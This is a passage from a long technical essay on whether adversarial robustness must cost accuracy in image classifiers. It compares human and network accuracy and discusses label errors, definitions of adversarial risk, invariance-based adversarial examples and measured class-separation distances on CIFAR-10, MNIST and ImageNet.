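| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Best human labeller | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

The sample has about one image per class, so these percentages are based on few images. The person classified roughly one more object image correctly than Greedy Soups did, and about 12 fewer animal images. The new review may also have favoured the networks slightly, because the panel re-examined the networks' mistakes but not the person's. Still, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports the same overall pattern in a much larger group of networks. Compared with the five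 people from 2020, 111 networks (30% of the group) had human-level accuracy and four exceeded it.

### How wrong labels favour networks

Comparisons that use the original ImageNet labels put people at a disadvantage. The makers of ImageNet searched the internet for pictures of a category and then asked annotators whether each picture showed it. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) point out in *Are we done with ImageNet?* that this can lead to mistakes, because a label can seem reasonable until the annotator sees the alternatives. Someone asked whether a picture shows a "passenger car" may say yes without knowing that "school bus" is also a category.

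Beyer and colleagues collected new labels by showing people up to eight candidate categories at once, with five people judging each image. The predictions of recent networks matched these new judgments better than the original labels did, but the study also found that networks had learned biases from the original labelling process. Pictures of desktop computers, for example, usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, which are ImageNet categories too. A classifier that chose at random among the correct answers would match the original label on about 30% of the "desktop computer" images, whereas two leading networks matched it on 71%.

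When a photograph contains several objects, a person has no good way to guess which one the original annotator chose as the label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that in 650 of 2,156 such photographs, most annotators chose a different main object from the official one. Networks still predicted the official label much more often than a random choice among the objects would.

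Estimates of how many ImageNet labels are wrong have grown. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, estimates that at least 6% of the validation images are mislabelled. Guo's November 2026 audit puts the figure at 11.1%, based on the complete re-annotation by Volkov and colleagues and excluding images on which annotators were unsure. With Beyer and colleagues' labels, it would be 15.7%. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images, so neither 11.1% nor 15.7% is precise.

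If about 11% of the original labels are wrong, someone who always named an object in the picture could score at most about 89% against them. They would lose further points on the 30% of images that show several listed objects. Yet the most accurate network that Vasudevan and colleagues tested scored 91.0%. If Guo's figure is right, that network must give the official label for at least 900 or so of the mislabelled images among the 50,000. It probably learned to do so from training images with similar errors.

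This complicates the trade-off as well as the comparison with people. If a robust network can no longer reproduce labelling errors, its measured clean accuracy falls even though it is no worse at recognising objects.

Wrong labels also account for many of the images that look hardest for networks. Guo ran 66 networks on the ImageNet validation set and found 1,892 images where none of them matched the label. Of those with a clear re-annotation, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed objects from several ImageNet classes. Only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single object that every network failed to identify.

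### Everyday objects and unusual poses

People compare well with networks when the categories are familiar and the photographs are unlike the networks' training images. Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects, often at odd angles or against unexpected backgrounds. They chose ten categories, including mugs, helmets and safety pins, with 60 images of each. On each trial, the 25 participants saw an image for 200 or 50 milliseconds, then a pattern that interrupted further visual processing, and then chose one of the ten names. They were right 92% of the time at 200 milliseconds and 86% at 50.

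When shown images for 200 milliseconds, people scored higher than all the convolutional networks, an older design, and the larger of two vision transformers, a newer one. The smaller transformer and CoCa, a model trained on images and text together, matched people. At 50 milliseconds, both transformers and CoCa scored slightly higher than people, but the evidence for a real difference was weak. Kul and Wills chose these short viewing times to limit people to a single quick pass through the visual system, so the human scores are conservative.

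Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, found a much larger human lead. They rotated computer models of 51 objects and asked people and networks to choose between two names for each picture, so guessing would score 50%. With unlimited time, people identified 98.9% of the rotated objects correctly, while the best pure-vision network identified 70.1%. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google's general-purpose model that accepts text and images, scored 97.7%. When people saw the pictures for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy fell close to the networks'.

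The researchers picked about half of these rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, got them wrong, which may have put networks at a disadvantage. On the half that EfficientNet got right, people scored nearly 100% and the best pure-vision network scored 82%. In the ObjectNet experiment, Kul and Wills also chose three categories because they were difficult for networks.

Both experiments show that a network may beat humans on a benchmark but not on other pictures of the same kinds of object. But they add little evidence against the image claim, because networks that struggle with unfamiliar photographs are probably well below the best possible accuracy, as Gemini's score suggests.

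### Ignored features or unfamiliar dogs

If people score lower because they ignore brittle features, their errors should occur on images whose robust features are missing or misleading, and practice should help little. If they score lower because of unfamiliar dog breeds, tiredness and tiny pictures, their errors should occur mostly in unfamiliar categories, differ from person to person and become rarer with practice.

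Most of the measurements suggest these more ordinary causes. The best labeller scored lower than Greedy Soups entirely because of errors on animals. The ImageNet annotator with more practice had less than half the other's error rate, though practice may not explain the whole difference, since they were different people. Nearly half of the less practised annotator's errors came from overlooking a category on the list. On CIFAR-10, polling 50 people removes almost the whole deficit. Ho-Phuoc expected people to do better on larger pictures of the same ten classes. No experiment here tests that directly, but it is plausible because people scored 97% to 99% on full-size ImageNet photographs of 590 kinds of object.

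But ignored features could also explain the result for animals. Telling similar breeds apart may require fine details of fur and markings, which a small perturbation might alter. If so, even someone who knew every breed would have to choose between robustness and accuracy. Shankar and colleagues consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience to check difficult labels, but they did not measure how accurately a specialist could label the dogs. They also note that some mixed breeds may be impossible to identify from a photograph.

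Linsley and colleagues provide better evidence that people and accurate networks use different features. They compared networks with recordings from neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the monkey brain involved in recognising objects. As networks improved on ImageNet, their internal activity predicted these neurons' responses better until accuracy reached about 70%, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in the responses. Above that accuracy, the predictions got worse as networks became more accurate.

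Their comparison with human behaviour bears more directly on robustness. In an online game, people marked the parts of a picture that they considered most useful for recognising the object. The researchers then mapped the pixels that most affected each network's answer and compared these maps with the human ones. An adversarially trained network matched people most closely, and its maps captured about half of the variation in the human maps. More accurate networks matched people less well, which Linsley and colleagues attribute to the networks' use of features such as background textures and statistics of the whole image.

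We would expect this pattern if people, like adversarially trained networks, make little use of brittle features. Ho-Phuoc's results with random noise also suggest this. One additional person labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with added noise and scored 90.1%, while the best network fell from 97.0% on clean images to 60.9%. However, that network had never trained on noisy images, and a single person is a small sample.

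So people probably ignore some features that networks use. But the trade-off account also requires that those features cause the networks' higher scores, and comparing the maps cannot establish this. The maps show where in a picture the useful information lies, but not whether a small perturbation could reverse it. The more accurate networks also differed from the adversarially trained one in design and training data, and some of the features they use may predict the habits of ImageNet's annotators better than they predict the object.

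A more direct test would give breed specialists and robust networks the animal photographs that trained people miss and standard networks get right. If the specialists could identify the animals, lack of knowledge would better explain the trained people's errors. If the specialists and robust networks failed on the same photographs, that would support the trade-off account.

Even without such a test, the ImageNet scores limit how much brittle features could explain. If brittle features caused the best labeller's entire deficit against Greedy Soups, they would account for 1.2 points of multi-label accuracy. Against a perfect classifier, they could account for no more than 2.6 points. Adversarial training lowered a network's single-label accuracy by 12.3 points in the ImageNet comparison by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues. Single-label and multi-label accuracy are not identical measures, but a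 person who kept the best labeller's accuracy under attack would show that most of the network's loss is avoidable.

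## Defining robustness by human judgment, 2018 to 2020

Whether a person keeps their accuracy under adversarial attack depends on what counts as a mistake. The usual definition of robust accuracy requires the original label for every perturbation within the budget, even one that turns the picture into something else. Suggala and colleagues argue that this requirement makes a trade-off appear where none exists.

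Suppose two inputs of different classes lie closer together than the perturbation budget. A classifier that gets both right has to change its answer somewhere between them, so it is not robust under the usual definition. It can meet that definition only by getting one of the two wrong. Suggala and colleagues reply that changing one input into the other is not an attack, because the correct answer changes too.

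Their alternative relies on a reference classifier, the judge whose answers define the true label of a perturbed input. For images, they propose human vision. A perturbation within the budget is adversarial only if it meets three conditions:

- The classifier and the reference agree on the unaltered input.
- The reference gives the same answer after the perturbation.
- The classifier gives a different answer after the perturbation.

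The adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which such a perturbation exists. If the classifier already disagrees with the reference on the original input, that counts as an ordinary error and does not add to the adversarial risk.

### Two classes that meet at a point

A one-dimensional example shows how much the definition matters. Let each input be a number between −1 and 1, labeled "positive" if it is 0 or more and "negative" otherwise. Positive inputs make up 80% of the data and negative inputs 20%, and each class is spread evenly over its half of the range. The attacker can move an input by up to 0.1.

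The Bayes-optimal classifier puts its boundary at 0 and makes no errors on clean data. But the attacker can push any input within 0.1 of the boundary across it, which costs this classifier 10% of the inputs under the usual definition. Moving the boundary to −0.1 protects all the positive inputs and sacrifices some of the rarer negative ones:

| Boundary | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, usual definition | Adversarial risk, Bayes-optimal reference |
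|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| −0.1 | 98% | 96% | 2% |

Under the usual definition, this is a real trade-off, since no classifier can exceed 96% robust accuracy here and reaching it lowers clean accuracy by two points. The trade-off disappears when the Bayes-optimal classifier is the reference. Moving an input from 0.05 to −0.05 changes the reference's output, so the move no longer counts as an attack. The classifier with the shifted boundary now has lower robust accuracy as well as lower clean accuracy, because an attacker can move an input from −0.15 to −0.05, which changes its output to "positive" while the reference's output stays "negative".

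Theorem 1 of Suggala and colleagues generalises this. They minimise the ordinary error plus λ times the adversarial risk, where λ is the weight given to robustness. **If the reference is Bayes-optimal, every classifier that minimises this sum is also Bayes-optimal, whatever the value of λ.** A classifier that always agrees with the reference has the lowest possible ordinary error, and it has no adversarial risk because its answer changes only where the reference's does. Any classifier that is not Bayes-optimal has a higher ordinary error and an adversarial risk of at least zero, so its sum is higher.

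The theorem is compatible with fragile networks, because several classifiers can be equally accurate on the inputs that occur and still differ on inputs that never occur, which an attacker may create. Suggala and colleagues prove that, for one such distribution, ordinary training finds a classifier with optimal accuracy and an adversarial risk of at least 95%. Adversarial training is then useful for choosing a robust one among the most accurate classifiers, and it need not lower accuracy.

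The usual definition leads to the same result if the data satisfy a margin condition, meaning that an input has zero probability of lying within ε of a point where the Bayes-optimal answer is different. In the example, this would hold if no input fell within 0.1 of the boundary. The labels can still be uncertain. Suggala and colleagues test the condition on two squares separated by a gap of width 2, where only 70% of the points in each square have its more common label. At budgets up to 1, half the gap, robust training still reaches the lowest possible error of 30%.

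They prove that, without a margin, putting enough weight on robustness always leads away from the Bayes-optimal classifier. Their proof compares that classifier with one that gives every input the same answer. The proof shows that robustness and accuracy conflict at extreme weights, but it does not show how much accuracy a sensible compromise would lose.

### When the person is the judge

A person used as the reference has zero adversarial risk by definition, because an adversarial perturbation would have to both leave that person's answer unchanged (the second condition) and change it (the third). This would be true even of someone who called a frog a truck after every faint change to the picture. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) adopt a similar definition and state explicitly that, under it, the true labelling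 function has no adversarial perturbations.

Suggala and colleagues start by treating human robustness as a fact, but their definition makes any human judge robust. Under that definition, the premise that small perturbations do not change people's answers can no longer serve as evidence in the argument from human vision.

The premise becomes testable again if the judge and the subject are different people. A panel with unlimited viewing time could set the true labels, and an individual would fail whenever a perturbation changed their answer but not the panel's. But a perturbation that misled the whole panel would still count as a change in the true label, so this test could not detect a weakness that everyone shares.

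Theorem 1 also assumes that the judge is Bayes-optimal. Suggala and colleagues consider this reasonable because people usually supply the labels. But individuals fall well short of the best network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a typical individual is not Bayes-optimal for the official labels. A poll of 50 people comes much closer.

Suggala and colleagues briefly discuss imperfect judges and accept that the trade-off then returns, because minimising ordinary error favours the Bayes-optimal classifier but minimising adversarial risk favours the judge. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the judge is a person who mistakenly puts the boundary at 0.05. This person has no adversarial risk but mislabels 4% of the inputs. The Bayes-optimal classifier mislabels none, but its adversarial risk is 2% because an attacker can move inputs from just below 0 to just above it, where the person still answers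 "negative". If λ, the weight on adversarial risk, is greater than 2, the person's mistaken boundary has the lower total risk.

### The 2018 distribution under the new definition

Tsipras and colleagues' distribution is a harder test because its classes do not simply meet at a boundary. Its strong feature predicts the class correctly 95% of the time, and the average of its weak features almost always does. Whether the trade-off disappears depends on the reference used to define robustness.

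If the reference is the Bayes-optimal classifier, it relies mostly on the average of the weak features. The attack in the 2018 proof moves that average to the other class, which usually changes the reference's answer, and when it does, the attack no longer counts. By Theorem 1, the most accurate classifier is then perfectly robust. But this result depends on treating a barely noticeable shift in each weak feature as a change in the true class. Someone who appeals to human vision could hardly accept the equivalent for photographs, which would be like saying that a frog has become a truck because an invisible perturbation makes "truck" the best statistical guess.

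Now suppose the reference uses only the strong feature, like a person who ignores brittle patterns. The attack need not change that feature, so the reference's answer stays the same and the attack counts in full. The 2018 proof and its limit on robust accuracy still apply, and the Bayes-optimal classifier has an adversarial risk of about 94%. Theorem 1 does not apply, because this reference is only 95% accurate. The conflict between robustness and accuracy remains, but is now described as a conflict between agreeing with the reference and agreeing with the labels.

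Theorem 1 therefore cannot refute the image claim, because it assumes that the human judge is Bayes-optimal. This assumption excludes the possibility Tsipras and colleagues raised, that brittle features contain information about the label that people do not use. The redefinition does remove trade-offs that arise only because an attacker moves inputs into another class, such as the one in the alternating-interval example that Zhang and colleagues used to motivate TRADES.

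Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that confusing definitions of robustness produces claims that only seem to contradict each other. Three definitions compare a classifier's answer on the perturbed input with different things:

| Definition | Compares the new answer with | Verdict when 0.05 moves to −0.05 and the boundary is at 0 |
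|---|---|---|
| Corrupted-instance | The original label | Wrong |
| Prediction-change | The classifier's own original answer | Changed |
| Error-region | The true label of the perturbed input | Right |

The usual definition of robust accuracy is the corrupted-instance one. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) rejects consistency alone as a standard because a program that always answers "frog" would be consistent. The error-region definition matches the aim best, but it requires true labels for inputs that nobody has labelled.

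Suggala and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by counting only perturbations that preserve the true label. Under their definition, a classifier incurs no penalty when a perturbation changes the true label, whether the classifier correctly changes its answer or wrongly keeps the old one.

### Networks that miss changes people see

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) named this opposite failure the invariance-based adversarial example, an input altered so that its true class changes but the network's prediction does not. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) developed a way to make such examples without reference to any particular network. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues then used this method in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) to show that robust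 training makes the failure more common.

They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to large perturbations. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched for a similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the test image to look more like it. The ℓ∞ budget, which limits how much any pixel can change, was either 0.3 or 0.4 of the full pixel range. The larger budget is almost 13 times the 8/255 used for CIFAR-10. One of the researchers also altered 50 randomly chosen digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

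Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a label other than the original. Everyone gave the same answer on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, so people were not simply confused by the task.

| ℓ∞ budget | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

These figures are the shares of altered digits that people saw as a different digit. On the program's successful examples at 0.3, a standard network agreed with the new human label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. Networks did progressively worse as their training budget increased, and even those trained at budgets below 0.1 missed more of these changes than a standard network did.

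One network had certified robustness. Its designers had proved that, for at least 87% of the test digits, no perturbation within a budget of 0.4 could change its answer from the original label. Across the program's 100 images at that budget, including the failed attacks, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for images that now showed a different digit.

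The same experiment tests human robustness under the usual definition. Since people settled on a new label for 88% of the 50 hand-altered digits, their collective robust accuracy on those images is at most 12%. The usual definition would therefore rank the certified network far above people because it keeps the original label when people see a different digit. No one should expect human vision to be robust at this perturbation budget, and a network that is robust there does not model human behavior.

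These networks still had about 99% clean accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to "overly robust" features, which predict the label in a particular dataset and survive large perturbations but do not define the class. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST, but presumably would not in handwriting generally. A network can rely on such features and score well because the test set contains no digits like the altered ones. The experiment shows that two kinds of robustness conflict, but not whether either one must lower clean accuracy.

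Training on both kinds of example reduces the conflict somewhat. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, added 500 invariance-based examples to adversarial training on MNIST, with labels chosen by ten people. They tested each network on 100 examples of each kind:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct on ordinary adversarial examples | Correct on invariance-based examples |
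|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues instead retrained the standard network with labels assigned by the attack program, its clean accuracy fell to 7.9%.

### Perturbation sets that respect the true label

Reducing the budget does not fully solve the problem, because an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm does not reflect what a change depicts. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, with a change of ℓ2 norm 19. Random noise of the same norm was imperceptible, so a budget large enough to allow that noise also allows the change from goldfinch to pineapple.

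They prove that an ideal distance measure would be as hard to find as an ideal classifier. Such a measure would always put two inputs of the same class closer together than two of different classes. Given that measure and one labelled example of each class, a program could classify any input correctly by finding the nearest example.

Researchers have still looked for approximations of human judgment. Muthukumar and colleagues measure a perturbation by how far it moves an image towards training images of other classes, relative to the distance to those images. In their ImageNet tests, this measure gave low values to most blur, noise and compression, even when the ℓ∞ norm was large, and high values to changes that turned one photograph into another of a different class. That is an easy case, and the tests do not show that the measure would also give a high value to a subtle edit like those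 on the hand-altered digits. Theoretical work avoids this difficulty because the researcher defines the label. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026), for instance, makes the label depend on a single direction in the input and allows the attacker to move only at right angles to that direction.

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) changed the training goal but kept the same perturbation set. Standard adversarial training pushes a network's class probabilities for a perturbed image towards the true probabilities for the original. Suppose an ambiguous image is a cat with probability 60%, and a slightly altered version is a cat with probability 55%. Standard training would penalize a network that output both probabilities correctly. Pang and colleagues instead compare the network's probabilities with the true ones for the perturbed image,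 so a network whose probabilities are always correct is also optimal under attack.

Nobody knows the true label probabilities for photographs, so they derived a substitute that can be applied by changing the loss in existing methods. With TRADES on a small CIFAR-10 network, the new loss raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.5% and left robust accuracy at about 49%. They measured robustness by the usual definition, assuming that the most probable label stays the same within the perturbation budget, so the gain did not come from a more lenient definition. They acknowledge that a trade-off remains in practice and attribute it to limited training data.

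If that assumption holds, no perturbation within the benchmark budget changes what people see. The usual definition and the reference-classifier definition then count the same perturbations, so redefining robustness cannot explain the accuracy that networks lose. Suggala and colleagues cite a user study by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter which suggests that the margin condition fails on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, or about 25/255. They left open whether it holds at the smaller budgets in normal use. Later researchers searched at 8/255 for invalid adversarial images, meaning perturbed images that people no longer see as belonging to their original class. Another approach is to measure how far apart images of different classes are.

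## The finding that image classes are well separated, 2020

If pictures of different objects are always far apart, an attacker who can make only small changes cannot turn one into the other, and a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues based their case against the image claim on this idea. Their argument combines measured distances between images with a proof, and does not rely on human vision. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) presents it as the counterargument to the view that the trade-off is inherent.

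### How far apart the classes are

A data distribution is r-separated if any two examples of different classes are at least 2r apart. The distance is 2r rather than r because an attacker can start from either example. If an image of a cat and an image of a dog are 2r apart, moving each by less than r cannot make them identical.

Yang and colleagues measured ℓ∞ distances in four datasets, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. For each training and test image, they found the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these distances, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

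| Dataset | Usual budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The last two rows leave out a few images. One SVHN picture appeared twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and another image was very noisy, so the researchers dropped three of the 73,257 training images. In Restricted ImageNet, three pictures appeared both as "cat" and as "dog", and two more were very noisy. A single duplicate with two labels makes the distance between classes zero, so strictly these datasets are not r-separated. Each such pair forces only one error, so the effect on accuracy is small.

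On CIFAR-10, the closest two training images of different classes are 0.212 apart, or 54 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. An attacker with the usual budget of 8 steps per image can close at most 16 of the 54 by moving both images. The training set is therefore r-separated with r = 0.106, more than three times the budget.

### Why separation allows perfect robustness

Yang and colleagues prove that **if a data distribution is r-separated, some classifier has 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy at every budget below r.** The proof constructs the classifier:

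1. For each class i, let dᵢ(x) be the distance from an image x to the nearest image that could belong to class i. The classifier chooses the class with the smallest distance.
2. Suppose x belongs to class y. Then d_y(x) = 0, and separation makes the distance to every other class at least 2r. The classifier therefore labels every unaltered image correctly.
3. Now an attacker moves x to x′, a distance of at most ε. By the triangle inequality, this changes the distance to any class by at most ε. The distance from x′ to class y is at most ε, and the distance to every other class is at least 2r − ε.
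4. If ε is less than r, then 2r − ε is greater than ε. Class y is still the closest, so the attack fails.

If the figures for CIFAR-10 held for every possible image, an attacked image would be at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other.

The proof also suggests training neural networks so that their class scores change slowly around the data. A function is locally Lipschitz at radius r, with constant L, if moving an input by any distance t up to r changes each output by at most L × t. Dividing the distances in the proof by r gives class scores with L = 1/r. A network whose scores change slowly should likewise be robust if the correct class leads by enough.

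To check that networks can represent such a classifier, Yang and colleagues trained some on the test images themselves. On CIFAR-10, these networks reached 100.00% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budget. Because the networks were tested on their training images, these scores don't measure accuracy on new photographs.

### Counting the conflicts an attacker can force

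Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, had already asked what the lowest robust error is that any classifier can achieve on a given dataset. If an image of a cat and an image of a horse are within 2ε of each other, the attacker can change both into the image halfway between them, and any classifier must get one of the two wrong.

Suppose we take k images from each of two classes and match as many conflicting pairs as possible, using no image twice. If there are m pairs, every classifier makes at least m errors on the 2k images. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that the best classifier makes exactly m, so the lowest possible robust error is m/(2k). Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, extends this count to distributions with infinitely many examples.

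They applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of two CIFAR-10 classes, which are cats and horses in the usual numbering. The forced error was zero up to an ℓ∞ budget of about 0.2, six times the usual budget. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, compared cats with dogs, which people often confuse, and still found no forced error at a budget of 40/255.

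*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extends the method to more than two classes, where three images from three classes can conflict at once. The extension cannot change the result for the CIFAR-10 training set at 8/255, because every conflict requires two images of different classes within 2ε of each other, and Yang and colleagues found none.

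Bhagoji and colleagues also show that a trade-off exists for some normally distributed data. Suppose each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and 101 features with variance 1. One feature has mean 2y and the other 100 have mean 0.2y. The most accurate classifier uses all of them and is right 99.8% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.2 can cancel the signal in the 100 weak features, so the most robust classifier ignores them. By their formula, its clean accuracy is 97.7%, about two points lower, and its robust accuracy is 96.4%, the highest any classifier can reach.

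Yet a sample of 2,000 examples per class from this distribution would almost certainly contain no conflicts, giving a forced error of zero. Two examples conflict only if they differ by at most 0.4 in every one of the 101 features, which almost never happens with this much random variation. A forced error of zero in a sample of photographs may be equally uninformative.

### From samples to distributions

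The comparison with the 2018 theorem has the same difficulty. In Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, the strong feature sometimes has the wrong sign and the weak features can take any value in either class. Any set of feature values could therefore belong to either class, so the distance between the classes is zero and the separation theorem does not apply. Yang and colleagues argue that photographs are different because their classes are separated. They add that the 2018 theorem requires a perturbation budget at least twice the mean of the weak features, while usual budgets are far below r.

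That comparison mixes the mean of a weak feature, which reflects how much the classes differ on average, with r, which reflects how far apart their closest examples are. With 10,000 weak features of mean 0.03 and a budget of 0.06, the trade-off provably holds. But in 50,000 examples drawn from this distribution, the smallest distance between classes would almost certainly exceed 4, more than 30 times 2ε. The sample would pass the separation test by a wider margin than any of the four image datasets.

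The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference between their corresponding values, and two unrelated images nearly always differ a lot somewhere. Two CIFAR-10 pictures pass the test if just one of their 3,072 values differs by more than 16 steps. In data with only a few dimensions, overlapping classes would soon produce close pairs that the test would detect, but with thousands of dimensions the test can miss even complete overlap.

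An experiment in the appendix of Yang and colleagues' paper makes this concrete. They gave the images random labels and measured the distances again, to show that images of the same class are closer together than images of different classes:

| Dataset | 2ε | Random labels, training to training | Random labels, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.290 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.125 | 0.098 |
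| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.012 | 0.102 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The smallest distances fell in every case. Restricted ImageNet now fails the test because it contains duplicates that received different labels, and SVHN fails within its training set, but MNIST and CIFAR-10 still pass. Even with random labels, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust on these particular CIFAR-10 pictures by memorising them. On new pictures with random labels, however, no classifier could have an expected accuracy above 10%. So passing the test does not show that any classifier can be accurate on new images, let alone robust.

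The average distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to its nearest neighbour with a different label is 0.479, compared with 0.476 when the labels are random. This suggests that the closest pictures are hardly more likely than others to show the same kind of object. The classifier in the proof works because it has access to every image that could belong to each class. A classifier that used only the training images instead would probably do poorly on new photographs.

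The smallest distance between classes in a dataset can also only fall as the dataset grows. Among Bhagoji and colleagues' 4,000 images of cats and horses, no cat was within about 0.4 of a horse, while the closest pair from different classes among all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images is 0.212 apart. These figures cover different sets of classes, so they do not show how fast the distance falls, and nobody knows where it would settle.

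Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers every image that could occur, while they measured only existing ones. They argue that close images of different classes must be rare, since none appear in the test sets. But an image can be close to the edge of its class even if the dataset contains no nearby image from another class. MNIST passes their separation test even at a budget of 0.3, yet Tramèr and colleagues turned some digits into others by hand within that budget. These digits may never occur naturally, but they show that the space between the classes contains digits people can read.

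Pydi and Jog gave a similar warning before Yang and colleagues' paper appeared. They doubted that the forced error would be zero at large budgets for the true distributions, and tried replacing each CIFAR-10 image with a normal distribution centred on it. At an ℓ2 budget of 3, the forced error rose from zero to at least 25%. But they chose distributions so wide that, for two images an average distance apart, the overlap forces an error of about 16% even without an attacker. The 25% therefore mostly reflects an assumption about what lies between known images. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also derives limits from the distribution of each class, which is unknown for photographs.

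Objectors to the trade-off don't need the classes to be strictly separated. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) replaces strict separation with a margin rate, the probability that an input is within a given distance of the Bayes-optimal classifier's boundary. If only 1% of photographs were within the usual perturbation size of the boundary, that classifier would keep all its clean accuracy and lose at most one percentage point under attack, which would refute any large trade-off. But nobody knows where the boundary is for photographs, so the margin rate can't be measured.

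The distances between classes show that a classifier could label the benchmark images without error at the usual perturbation budgets, apart from the few images that the researchers removed. But the claim about images covers photographs in general. Human vision could provide the evidence that the separation finding lacks, because people classify photographs they have never seen and so cannot have memorised the answers.

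### Estimating overlap from human labels

Disagreement among people might reveal whether classes overlap, even if the distances between images cannot. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* uses this disagreement to answer the separation argument. Taking and compressing a photograph loses information, so some pictures could show either of two things, such as a cat or a dog seen from behind. In the votes that Peterson and colleagues collected, people disagreed about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 test images. If a picture really could be a cat or a dog, it belongs to both classes, and the distribution is not r-separated for any r above zero.

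The figure of a third overstates the ambiguity, because a picture counts as ambiguous if even one of about 50 votes differs, and that vote may be a mistake. Suggala and colleagues also showed, with two squares whose labels were uncertain, that ambiguity alone does not create a trade-off. The best answer must also change within the perturbation budget.

The same paper estimates that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. Certified robust accuracy counts only images for which provably no perturbation within the budget causes a misclassification. The paper argues that requiring robustness spreads each image's label over all the images within the budget. This blurs the classes, and the paper proves that blurring can never reduce the lowest possible error. But blurring need not increase that error either, because the blurred classes still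 do not touch if the original classes are r-separated and the budget is below r.

The ceiling therefore depends on how much the classes overlap, which the paper estimates by placing a smooth bump of probability around each known image. With only 50,000 images in a space of 3,072 dimensions, the choice of bump largely determines the answer. The ceiling is also hard to reconcile with results from actual networks. The most robust network in Bunzel's comparison scored 75.28% under attack at 8/255, four times the budget used for the ceiling. For the ceiling to hold, the attacks would have to miss errors on nearly 8% of all test images.

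Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, use the human votes more carefully. Some earlier estimates of the limit on robustness considered only how the images cluster, so reassigning the labels would not change the estimates. Zhang and Evans give each image an uncertainty score, which is one minus the share of votes for the official label, plus the largest share for any other label. A picture officially labelled "cat" that gets 70% of its votes for that label and 30% for "dog" scores 0.6. They found that images that leading networks misclassify have much higher scores than randomly chosen images.

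They then estimated the highest robust accuracy possible for classifiers that make about as many errors as current ones, and make them on images with similarly uncertain labels. At a perturbation size of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this limit was much lower than the estimates that ignored labels. This suggests that errors on ambiguous images leave many neighbouring images open to attack. The limit does not apply to classifiers that make fewer errors, so it leaves open whether the best possible classifier would face a trade-off.

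### Why trained networks still lose accuracy

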